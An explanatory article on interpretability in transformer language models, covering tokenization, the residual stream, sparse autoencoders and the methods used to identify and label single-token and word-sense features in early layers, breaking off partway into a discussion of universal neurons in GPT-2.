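# Token-level and polysemy features in the early layers of transformer language models

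## Tokens, layers and features

The word "left" means "departed" in "by the time he left America" and names a side of the body in "held at the right thigh by the left hand". Both phrases come from *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, by Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), which uses sentences like these to trace where a language model separates the two senses. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It starts from the same list of numbers for "left" in both phrases, so it must use the surrounding words to separate the senses somewhere in its layers, the sequence of processing steps that make up the network.

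Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. In the first few layers, they find many internal signals that each respond to one word or word fragment. Explaining what such a signal is, and how it could come to respond to only one sense of "left", requires some knowledge of how text enters the model and what the layers do to it.

### From text to tokens

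A model represents every text as a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) compares ways of dividing text into tokens, using the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." The sentence is 36 tokens long if each character is a token and 7 if each word is. Using whole words, however, requires a very large vocabulary, and words outside it can't be represented. In practice, models use subwords. Common words have their own entries, and the tokenizer builds rarer words from fragments such as "ing" and "pre".

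Byte pair encoding, the method used for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), builds a vocabulary of tokens from single characters. It counts which two neighbouring symbols occur together most often in a training text, joins them into a new symbol and repeats. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) applies the procedure to a tiny text made of forms of "fast" and "tall". The first merge joins "t" and "a", the second adds "l", and some rounds later "taller" is split into "tall" and "er". The procedure uses only counts, so although this split resembles a grammatical one, another training text would give other pieces.

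Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the space doesn't need its own token. As a result, " table" and "table" (after an opening bracket, for example) are different strings, as are " Table" and "TABLE", and each can have its own vocabulary entry. A word can have six forms, because it can appear with or without a leading space and in lowercase, with an initial capital, or in all capitals. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) counts these forms in cl100k, a vocabulary that OpenAI released in 2022. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 as single tokens. These words have an average of 4.2 forms each in the vocabulary, and 771 have all six.

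A word can also split differently depending on whether a space precedes it. For 5,178 words in cl100k, one of the two spacings is a single token while the other is two or more. For example, " together" can be one token while "together" is split into "to" and "gether". Each token has its own embedding vector, which training adjusts separately, so the model has to learn any relationship between " Table" and "table". Tokenizers can avoid much of this. Land and Meister tried one that marks word boundaries with one special token and capitals with another, so that "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can share a token. They took the idea partly from reverse-engineering work on the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models.

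The word "left" is the same token in the phrases about the man and the hand, because both times it is a space followed by four lower-case letters.

### The residual stream

The model first looks up each token in its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry (50,257 rows in GPT-2). The row for " left" becomes the token's starting vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The row for " left" is the same whatever the surrounding words are, so both senses of the word start at the same point.

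What follows is easiest to picture as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) do in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. At any depth the stream is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything earlier layers have added. A layer has an attention part and then an MLP part. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ before layer $\ell$, and one leaves out the rescaling that models apply before each part, the layer computes

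$$m_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell,h}(x_1^{\ell},\dots,x_i^{\ell}), \qquad x_i^{\ell+1} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(m_i^{\ell}).$$

Layers are numbered from 0, so $x_i^0$ is the embedding and $x_i^1$ is the vector after layer 0. A measurement "at layer 0" could refer to either vector. The difference is large for an ambiguous word like "left", because only the vector after layer 0 can contain information about the context.

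The index $h$ runs over the attention heads, the only parts that carry information from one position to another. A head compares the vector at position $i$ with the vector at each position $j$ up to $i$, turns the resulting scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the stream at $i$. The weights determine which positions the head copies from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$, learned in training, determines what it copies.

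The condition $j \le i$ is the left-to-right rule. Most current language models learn by predicting the next token, and this training would be pointless if a position could use the tokens after it. So in "he left America" the vector at "left" can use information from "he" but not from "America". In "by the left hand" the most helpful word, "hand", comes after "left", so the model can use only "by the" and, further back, "right thigh". BERT, the older Google model that Yun and colleagues studied, lets every position use tokens on both sides. A result about ambiguous words in BERT may therefore not carry over to GPT-2 or Gemma.

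The MLP part works on each position alone. It consists of units called neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Neuron $u$ takes the product of the incoming vector with its input weights, passes it through a nonlinear function $g$, and adds the corresponding multiple of its output weights to the stream:

$$n_u = g(w_u^{\mathrm{in}} \cdot m_i), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(m_i) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u^{\mathrm{out}}.$$

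One can think of the input weights as a pattern and $n_u$ as the strength of the match. After the last layer, an output matrix (the unembedding) converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The model then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Neurons are a reasonable place to start looking for where a model represents "left". The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match and get the same model. The function $g$ breaks that symmetry by acting on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

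Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. "Polysemous" instead describes a word with several meanings, regardless of how a model represents it. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two terms in a footnote. Its example of a polysemous word is "space", which can mean where astronauts walk or the gap between a person's teeth. "Left" is polysemous too, but a signal that responds to "left" in both senses and to nothing else is not polysemantic, because it has one simple description, the token " left".

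The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons begins with features. The term has no agreed definition, but most researchers in this area treat a feature as a direction in the model's activations that responds to one describable property of the input. A direction can involve many neurons, so each neuron can take part in many features. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more features than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Two nearly perpendicular features interfere slightly when both are active. If most features are inactive on most tokens, as a feature for "left" would be, this interference seldom matters, and the model gains far more from the additional features than it loses.

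Neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, four equally common features are each followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and instead decomposed the activations of ordinary models after training.

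### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that does the taking apart. Researchers run a large amount of text through a finished model and record its activation vectors at one place, for instance the residual stream after layer 0. They then train the autoencoder to rewrite each recorded vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

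$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The $W$ terms are learned matrices and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. Entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. There are usually many more features than dimensions. For example, a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features for 768 dimensions. The encoder has its own weights, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a direction determines which inputs activate a feature only together with its offset and the activation function. Two features with almost the same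 decoder vector can therefore be active on different text.

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

the reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ that grows as more features become active, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them. The penalty is essential. With 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions, endless combinations rebuild any given vector equally well, and only the demand for few active features narrows the choice. The bet is that if the model itself stores its information as sparse features in superposition, the sparsest good reconstruction will recover them.

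The main versions of the sparse autoencoder differ in how they choose the active features. A ReLU autoencoder keeps every positive encoder score and sets the negative ones to zero. A penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) keeps the number of positive scores small. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no such penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought this method to large language models. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder, which learns a threshold for each feature. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero, and it is trained with a penalty on the number of active features (the L0 norm).

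The later versions address problems with the first. An L1 penalty depends on the size of an activation as well as its presence. Suppose a vector consists of one feature of true strength $s$ along a decoder vector of length one. The autoencoder then minimizes $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the best $f$ is $s - \lambda/2$, which is always too small. ReLU also lets through weak positive scores on tokens where the feature should be inactive. Lowering the encoder's offset suppresses those scores but also shrinks the true activations. A separate threshold removes the weak scores without changing the strong ones. TopK keeps the same number of features active for every token, so a comma gets as many as a rare surname. BatchTopK relaxes this by choosing the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) considers BatchTopK and JumpReLU the state of the art, and notes that after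 training a BatchTopK autoencoder becomes a JumpReLU autoencoder with a single threshold for all features.

All of these are in use. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used public ReLU autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, JumpReLU ones for Google's Gemma models and TopK ones for Meta's Llama, and found that features that respond to a single word concentrate in the early layers. It is unclear how much of such a pattern belongs to the model, because the autoencoder's loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, not words or meanings. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

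### Ablation, patching and the logit lens

Three techniques help to check what a feature, neuron or head does in the model.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero or with an average over other inputs, to measure how the model's output changes. Ferrando and colleagues caution that using zeros can put a model in states that ordinary text never produces, so some of the change in output may come from the unusual state rather than the missing contribution.

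Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher could store the vector at "left" from "by the time he left", insert it at the same layer into the run on "by the left", and check whether the predicted next word shifts from a body part to a place. If it does, the vector at that layer contained information about the sense of "left" that the later layers use.

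The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every vocabulary entry, skipping the remaining layers. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of what a vector holds, and it works poorly in early layers. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gives no interpretable prediction before layer 21 of the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B.

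## How a feature is identified from the text that activates it

Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features that are numbered but not named. Researchers name a feature afterwards by running the model on a large amount of text and looking for a pattern in the places where the feature is active. Different readers can find different patterns. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, feature 1556 of an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has two labels written by OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is about a word, "instances of the word 'overlay' or related terms", while GPT-4o mini's is about an idea, "words associated with overlapping concepts or layers". Choosing between them requires knowing how researchers collect the examples behind such labels, and how both the examples and the labels can go wrong.

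### From a corpus to a token histogram

Researchers first cut a large body of text, called a corpus, into short passages and run them through the model. At every token, they apply the autoencoder's encoder to the activation vector from the chosen place in the model, and they store each position where the feature's activation is above zero. A stored passage, together with the feature's activation on each of its tokens, is called an activation example.

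Most features are active so rarely that the choice of corpus matters. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran Google's Gemma-2-9B on 10 million tokens of web text. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features per layer, 30% of the features were active at most 200 times, and 15% were never active. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% were never active. So a feature without examples may still respond to a kind of text that the corpus lacks.

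Researchers usually read the strongest examples first and then add weaker ones, commonly in one of two ways. Bricken and colleagues divide the range from zero to the feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sample from each. Paulo and colleagues rank all the activations by strength and take the same number from each tenth of the ranking. Weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, so most of those tenths lie near the bottom of the range, and strong examples make up a much smaller share of the sample than they do with equal intervals.

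For a feature that seems to follow a particular word, one can simply count tokens. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, plot a token histogram, which shows how often each token occurs in each range of activation strength. Here is an invented one for a feature that might respond to the word "left":

| Activation | Active tokens | Forms of "left" | Share |
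|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 6 to 8 | 155 | 150 | 97% |
| 4 to 6 | 240 | 210 | 88% |
| 2 to 4 | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| 0 to 2 | 900 | 60 | 7% |

The feature is active on 1,635 tokens, of which 580 (35%) are forms of "left". Among tokens with an activation above 4, the share is 92%. Someone who read only the 40 strongest examples would wrongly conclude that the feature responds only to "left".

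Bricken and colleagues call this share specificity, which is how often the hypothesized pattern is present when the feature is active. They call the converse sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the pattern is present. If "left" occurs 600 times in the invented corpus, the feature's sensitivity is 580/600, or 97%. Counting only activations above 4 raises specificity to 92% but lowers sensitivity to 67%. In machine learning, the two quantities are usually called precision and recall. Statisticians use "specificity" to mean the share of pattern-free tokens on which the feature is inactive, which for rare words nearly always makes the feature look more selective than it is. If a word makes up one token in 10,000, and a feature is active on every occurrence and on one in 1,000 of the other tokens, the feature is correctly inactive on 99.9% of the other tokens, but only about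 one in eleven of its activations falls on the word.

Real features show the same decline in specificity from strong to weak activations. One feature in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% for activations above 5 and 25% where the feature is barely active. The feature does not respond to all Arabic script. It is inactive on several occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script feature is active in exactly those places.

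Cunningham and colleagues' main example is a feature for the apostrophe. Apostrophes dominate the histogram of its activations, especially at the high end, and its weaker activations fall on similar tokens such as other punctuation marks. For comparison, they looked for the residual stream coordinate that best represents an apostrophe. Apostrophes also account for a large fraction of that coordinate's highest activations, but for very little of its middle and lower range. Looking only at the top examples would therefore have made the coordinate seem much more like the feature than it is.

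But a token histogram leaves out the context. Cunningham and colleagues also found one apostrophe feature for contractions like "I'll" and another for contractions like "don't", and both would produce a histogram full of apostrophes. The table above would likewise look the same whether the invented feature responded to "left" in every sense or only when it means "departed".

### A numerical rule for single-token features

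Nobody can inspect histograms for the 3.9 million features that Cho and colleagues analyzed. They use a rule instead, applied to each feature's 20 strongest activations as Neuronpedia stores them. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activation values, and $t_i$ is the token in slot $i$ after removing capitals and the leading space, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \max_t \frac{\lvert\{i \le 20 : t_i = t\}\rvert}{20}.$$

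A single-token feature must have a purity of at least 0.6, which means one word fills at least 12 of the 20 slots, and a gap of at least 0.3. Purity is meant to show that one word fills the list, and the gap is meant to show that this word stands out from the others. The feature's top token must also be a complete word, which in practice means a token that begins with a space.

The invented "left" feature shows a problem with the gap. Its 20 strongest activations all fall on "left", so its purity is 1. But if the top two are 9.8 and 9.7, the gap is 0.01 and the feature fails. When the same word fills the top two slots, the gap measures how unevenly the feature responds to two occurrences of that word and gives no information about other words. A perfect detector that gave exactly 9.8 for every " left" would have a gap of zero.

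Keeping a single slot for each vocabulary entry could fix the gap, but the feature would then fail on purity. If the feature reaches 9.8 on " left" and 6.1 on " Left", the gap is 0.38, which passes. But even a word with all six combinations of spacing and capitals in the vocabulary would fill only six of the 20 slots, a purity of 0.3. Cho and colleagues note that their program also groups inflected forms with the same stem, which helps with "follow", "follows" and "following" but not with "left" and "leaving".

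The published examples don't settle which reading is correct. A feature for "commenting" has a gap of 0.42 and a purity of 0.81, and its top activations include "commented", "comment" and "comments", which looks like a list of different word forms. But a count over 20 slots can only give multiples of 0.05, and seven of the eight published purities, including 0.81, are not multiples of 0.05. The grouping by stem is also loose. The feature for "Parks" includes "parking", which has a different meaning, and "Recreation", which is a different word. Some of the features that pass are better described as responding to a family of words.

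Is a gap of 0.3 strict? Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative and compare the gap with a chance model, a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a feature's activation at random among 20 tokens. In that model the 99th percentile of the gap is 0.77. But this is a reason to think the threshold is lenient. A strict threshold is one that chance rarely passes, and 0.3 is far below the value that chance exceeds one time in a hundred. In the simplest version of the model every division is equally likely. The 20 shares then behave like independent exponential variables divided by their sum, and the largest such variable exceeds the next by an exponential amount independent of it. This gives

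$$P(\text{gap} \ge 0.3) = \prod_{j=2}^{20} \frac{j}{j + 3/7} \approx 0.35.$$

About a third of random features would pass. This simplest version has a 99th percentile near 0.68, so the version that gave the figure of 0.77 produces larger gaps, and even more random features would probably pass with it.

The selectivity must come mostly from the other conditions. In GPT-2 Small, the gap and purity thresholds together select 4,227 features, and requiring a complete word reduces them to 364. The count also depends on the stored data. When Cho and colleagues downloaded the activations again with only ten slots per feature, the same thresholds selected 164, though they caution that the two downloads are not on a common scale.

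As a check, Cho and colleagues looked at the Neuronpedia labels, which contain the top token for 64% of the 364 features, compared with 8% of the remaining features. Requiring a gap of at least 0.4 and a purity of at least 0.7 raises the figure to 81% but leaves only 148 features. The models that write such labels also work from activation examples, so the labels aren't quite independent of the activations, although Cho and colleagues regard them as independent.

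### Comparing decoder vectors with token embeddings

Their other detector, decoder-alignment detection, uses a feature's decoder vector instead of text. They needed it because the activation rule found almost nothing in the public autoencoders for Llama. The makers of those autoencoders had converted them from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which changed the distribution of activations. For each feature, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the decoder vector and every row of the model's embedding matrix, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The token with the highest similarity becomes the feature's target. The feature counts as single-token if this similarity exceeds 0.2 and the gap between the two highest similarities, calculated with the same formula as before, is larger than for 99% of the features in that layer. Targets that are whitespace or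 special tokens don't count.

This avoids the problem of repeated words, since each vocabulary entry appears only once in the comparison. But by design, at most 1% of a layer's features can pass (163 of 16,384), so the detector can find the features that look most like a single embedding but can't measure how common they are. It also favours features that respond to only one form of a word. If " left" and " Left" have similar embeddings, a feature that responds equally to both will be about equally close to each, so its gap will be small.

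A feature's decoder vector doesn't determine when the feature is active. Cho and colleagues checked how well the two match in the Llama autoencoders. All 2,872 features they selected were active on their target token at least once in 4,096 passages. This rules out a complete mismatch, but a feature could pass the check and still be active on a hundred other words. The features selected by the activation rule provide somewhat better evidence. Their decoder vectors have a mean cosine similarity of 0.67 with the embedding of their top token, compared with 0.39 for other features.

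### Automatic labels and their scores

If a feature responds to something other than a word, neither detector can identify what that is. Researchers then need a description, and since 2023 they have mostly had language models write it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI started this approach with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 some text on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and asked for a short explanation. They then scored the explanation by a method called simulation scoring, in which GPT-4 was given only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

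Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to autoencoder features, using 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text. GPT-4 labeled each feature from five of its 20 strongest fragments, and GPT-3.5 used the label to simulate the feature on five strong fragments and five random ones. Among the first five features after layer 1 of a small model, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no label. Including strong fragments makes the task easier, because separating large activations from zeros raises the score. Scores were much lower with random fragments only. But ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, and a random sample of that size will probably miss a rare feature.

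Paulo and colleagues made scoring cheaper by asking simpler questions. Their labelling model, Llama 3.1 70B, sees 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. A scoring model then uses the label to separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. They compared several ways of doing this with human ratings of 81 labels:

| Method | What the scoring model does | Correlation with human ratings |
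|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens fit the label | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Judges whether a whole passage activates the feature | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Measures whether the label makes the passage easier to predict | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Compares vector summaries of label and passage | 0.32 |

Writing labels for a million features costs about $200 in their setup. Scoring 100,000 labels by fuzzing costs $676, so checking a label is more than thirty times as expensive as writing it. Simulation costs at least five times as much as fuzzing. This may be one reason so many public labels have not been thoroughly tested.

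Comparing fuzzing with detection can show what a label gets wrong. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B is active on "is" in phrases like "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognized "is" when it was marked, but couldn't pick out the passages where the feature was active. The label described the right kind of token but was too vague about the context.

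For ambiguous words, the main weakness of these scores is the choice of passages that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature responds only to "left" meaning "departed", and its test contains 100 passages that activate it and 100 random ones. Hardly any of the random passages will contain "left", so the label "the word 'left'" will classify nearly all 200 correctly, as will the accurate label. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a specific context. They suggest using harder passages, taken from those that activate features with similar decoder vectors. Testing a claim about a word sense requires passages that use the same word in its other senses.

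The labelling model's instructions can also discourage it from naming specific words. Paulo and colleagues tell the model to summarise patterns, and their prompt includes "Don't focus on giving examples of important tokens". This suits a feature about legal disputes, but not a feature for " overlay", which is best described by naming the token. In a random sentence that they annotated, one layer 0 feature was labelled as nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts. The label scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5. They found that scores were generally lower in the earliest layers. Single-token features should be the easiest to describe, so the prompt may partly explain the low scores, although nobody seems to have tested this.

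*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels from decoder directions rather than activation examples, but it still filters its reference labels with a language model that reads such examples. This model is instructed to reject features whose marked tokens have unrelated meanings or functions. It could therefore reject a feature that activates on " left" in all its senses, even though the label "the token ' left'" describes that feature completely.

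### Why the strongest examples mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about identifying a feature from its top examples. BERT places a special token at the start of each input, and researchers often use that token's final vector as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected this vector for 624,712 sentences from four sources and looked at its coordinates, which they call neurons. The sentences with the highest values for coordinate 221 differed by source. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about what a song means, which on its own would suggest a feature for song titles. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events, and in novels they were about characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

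Coordinate 221 was typical. Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for single coordinates, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions had patterns about as often as coordinates, in 82% of their top-example sets. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything in particular.

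Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each text source occupies its own region of the vector space, so the sentences furthest in any direction come from a different part of the space for each source. Second, nearby sentences within a region resemble each other, so those at its edge usually share something. Third, people are good at finding patterns. One annotator found them in 92% of the sentence sets and another in 56%.

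These results concern whole-sentence vectors at the end of BERT, and Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at two earlier layers. A feature that responds to one token in layer 0 is much simpler, and any corpus that contains the token will reveal it. But the same mistake is possible on a smaller scale. In a corpus of news reports where "left" nearly always means "departed", a feature for the token will look like a feature for that sense. Checking several corpora, as they recommend, would expose the mistake if one of them contained enough driving directions.

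Text from the same corpus that activates a feature more weakly also helps identify it. Paulo and colleagues had a model label one feature twice, once from its top examples and once from examples across the whole range of activation. The first label described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The second also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second label scored higher on both fuzzing (0.95 versus 0.80) and detection (0.93 versus 0.74), so the feature seems to respond largely to a string of letters rather than to the concept of a buffer.

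Examples from the whole activation range produce better labels on average, but not for every feature. For another feature, the top examples led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests, while examples from the whole range led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54. The weak activations may have been noise, or they may have belonged to a second pattern that the labelling model missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used top examples and reports that its labels had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64. The labels fitted the strongest examples but missed many of the weaker ones.

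### Testing a label on new text

All of this evidence comes from text already in a corpus, but researchers can also test a feature on newly written text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They deliberately left out the feature's label because an inaccurate label could lead the model to write texts that don't activate the feature, even if the feature is sensitive.

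Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on new texts meant to fit their labels. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts don't seem to be the cause, since people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. So a feature with a clear label can still fail to activate on much of the text that the label describes. The true share of such features may be higher, because the researchers had to exclude most of the 10,000 features they sampled. Some were too rare, and others were no longer active once the passage had been cut to ten tokens on either side.

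One can test whether a feature depends on context by moving the tokens that activate it into different text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does this for features that seem to respond to reasoning, inserting the tokens that activate each feature most into text that contains no reasoning. If the feature still becomes strongly active, the tokens are enough to activate it. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidate features responded at least weakly to the tokens alone. A person reading the examples that activate these features might well have thought they detected something more sophisticated than words such as "therefore".

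Minimal pairs, two texts that differ in one respect, allow finer tests. "Yesterday she left" can be paired with "Turn to the left", which uses the same word in a different sense, or with "Yesterday she departed", which expresses the same sense with a different word. A feature for the token "left" should respond equally to the two sentences that contain it and less to "Yesterday she departed". A feature for the idea of departure should respond equally to the two sentences about leaving and less to "Turn to the left". A feature that needs both the word and the sense should be active only on "Yesterday she left". In GPT-2, the words that indicate the sense must come before "left", because the model uses only earlier tokens as context. Minegishi and colleagues have built a large test from pairs that use the same word in different senses.

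Language models can now do much of this work. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent keeps several competing explanations of a feature and revises them through repeated tests. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has an agent generate, refine and rank hypotheses about features in Gemma-2-2B. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) instead gives the agent a concept and has it find the matching feature, writing up to 64 test texts per request. The agent's final choice is tested on separate texts, so it cannot succeed just by writing texts that suit its hypothesis. *From Input to Output* (2026) calls for three descriptions of a feature: what activates it, what it does to the model's output when amplified, and how the two are related.

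A feature's effect on the model's output matters because some features have no simple description in terms of input. Paulo and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no obvious pattern. For token-level features in early layers, it is usually better to start with the input.

### Deciding between the two "overlay" labels

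Feature 1556 belongs to an autoencoder trained on the residual stream before layer 0 has run, when the vector contains nothing about the context except the token's position. The feature can therefore respond only to particular tokens, not to a discussion of overlapping layers. The two labels differ on which tokens those are.

The labels need to be more precise before testing, because "or related terms" in the first label is compatible with almost any result. A stricter version is that the feature responds only to forms of "overlay". The second label then implies that the feature also responds to words with a similar meaning but a different spelling, such as "superimposed".

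The output scores on the feature's page suggest a third possibility, that the feature detects the word fragment " overl". Neuronpedia applies the logit lens to the decoder vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The fragment comes first at 3.82, ahead of " overlay" at 2.54. Scores then drop sharply to 1.26 for " overd" and 1.21 for " outl", while " overlapping" and " overse" both score 1.07. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output, so the list is also a rough version of decoder-alignment detection, which would identify the fragment as the target. Neither label mentions the fragment. The listed tokens are more alike in spelling than in meaning, although "imposed" is also listed, at 1.01.

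Each hypothesis predicts something different for a few well-chosen tokens:

| Input token | Forms of "overlay" | Idea of overlapping | Fragment " overl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| " overlay" | Active | Active | Inactive or weak |
| " overlapping" | Inactive | Active | Inactive or weak |
| " layered" or "imposed" | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| " overl" in a word unrelated to layers | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

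For the last row, one would look for a word that GPT-2's tokenizer splits after " overl", perhaps "overlord". Whole sentences are unnecessary because "The map has an overlay" and "They built an overlay network" must give the same activation if "overlay" is in the same position. A difference would point to a mistake in the setup.

The feature can also be identified without a corpus. The passages used for the feature's page are 128 tokens long, so GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 6.4 million possible input vectors, one for each token at each position, which is few enough to run them all through the encoder. The resulting list of every token that activates the feature, with exact strengths, would describe it better than either label. If " overlay" and " overl" are both high and everything else is near zero, the feature responds to a word and a fragment of related words. If "superimposed" or its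 pieces are also high, GPT-4o mini's label was closer, but even then the feature would only reflect similar embeddings, with no contribution from the surrounding text.

This test is needed even when labels agree. Feature 260 of the same autoencoder has two labels on Neuronpedia that roughly match, one about medical conditions and disabilities and the other about disability and related concepts. Its highest output scores are close together and are all for forms of one word: 3.73 for " disability", 3.22 for " disabilities" and 3.11 for " Disability". This feature too can respond only to single tokens, although both labels sound like topics. Running the encoder on " wheelchair" would show whether the feature responds to it.

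## Features that respond to a single word in the first layers

Individual neurons can also respond to a single word, so word detectors aren't found only in sparse autoencoders. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found such neurons while comparing copies of GPT-2 that differ only in their random starting weights. They expected neurons that recur across copies to have simpler meanings than neurons that appear in only one.

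### Single-word and previous-token neurons

Gurnee and colleagues ran five copies of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation will arise by chance, so they subtracted the highest correlation they found after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5 across the four other copies. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed.

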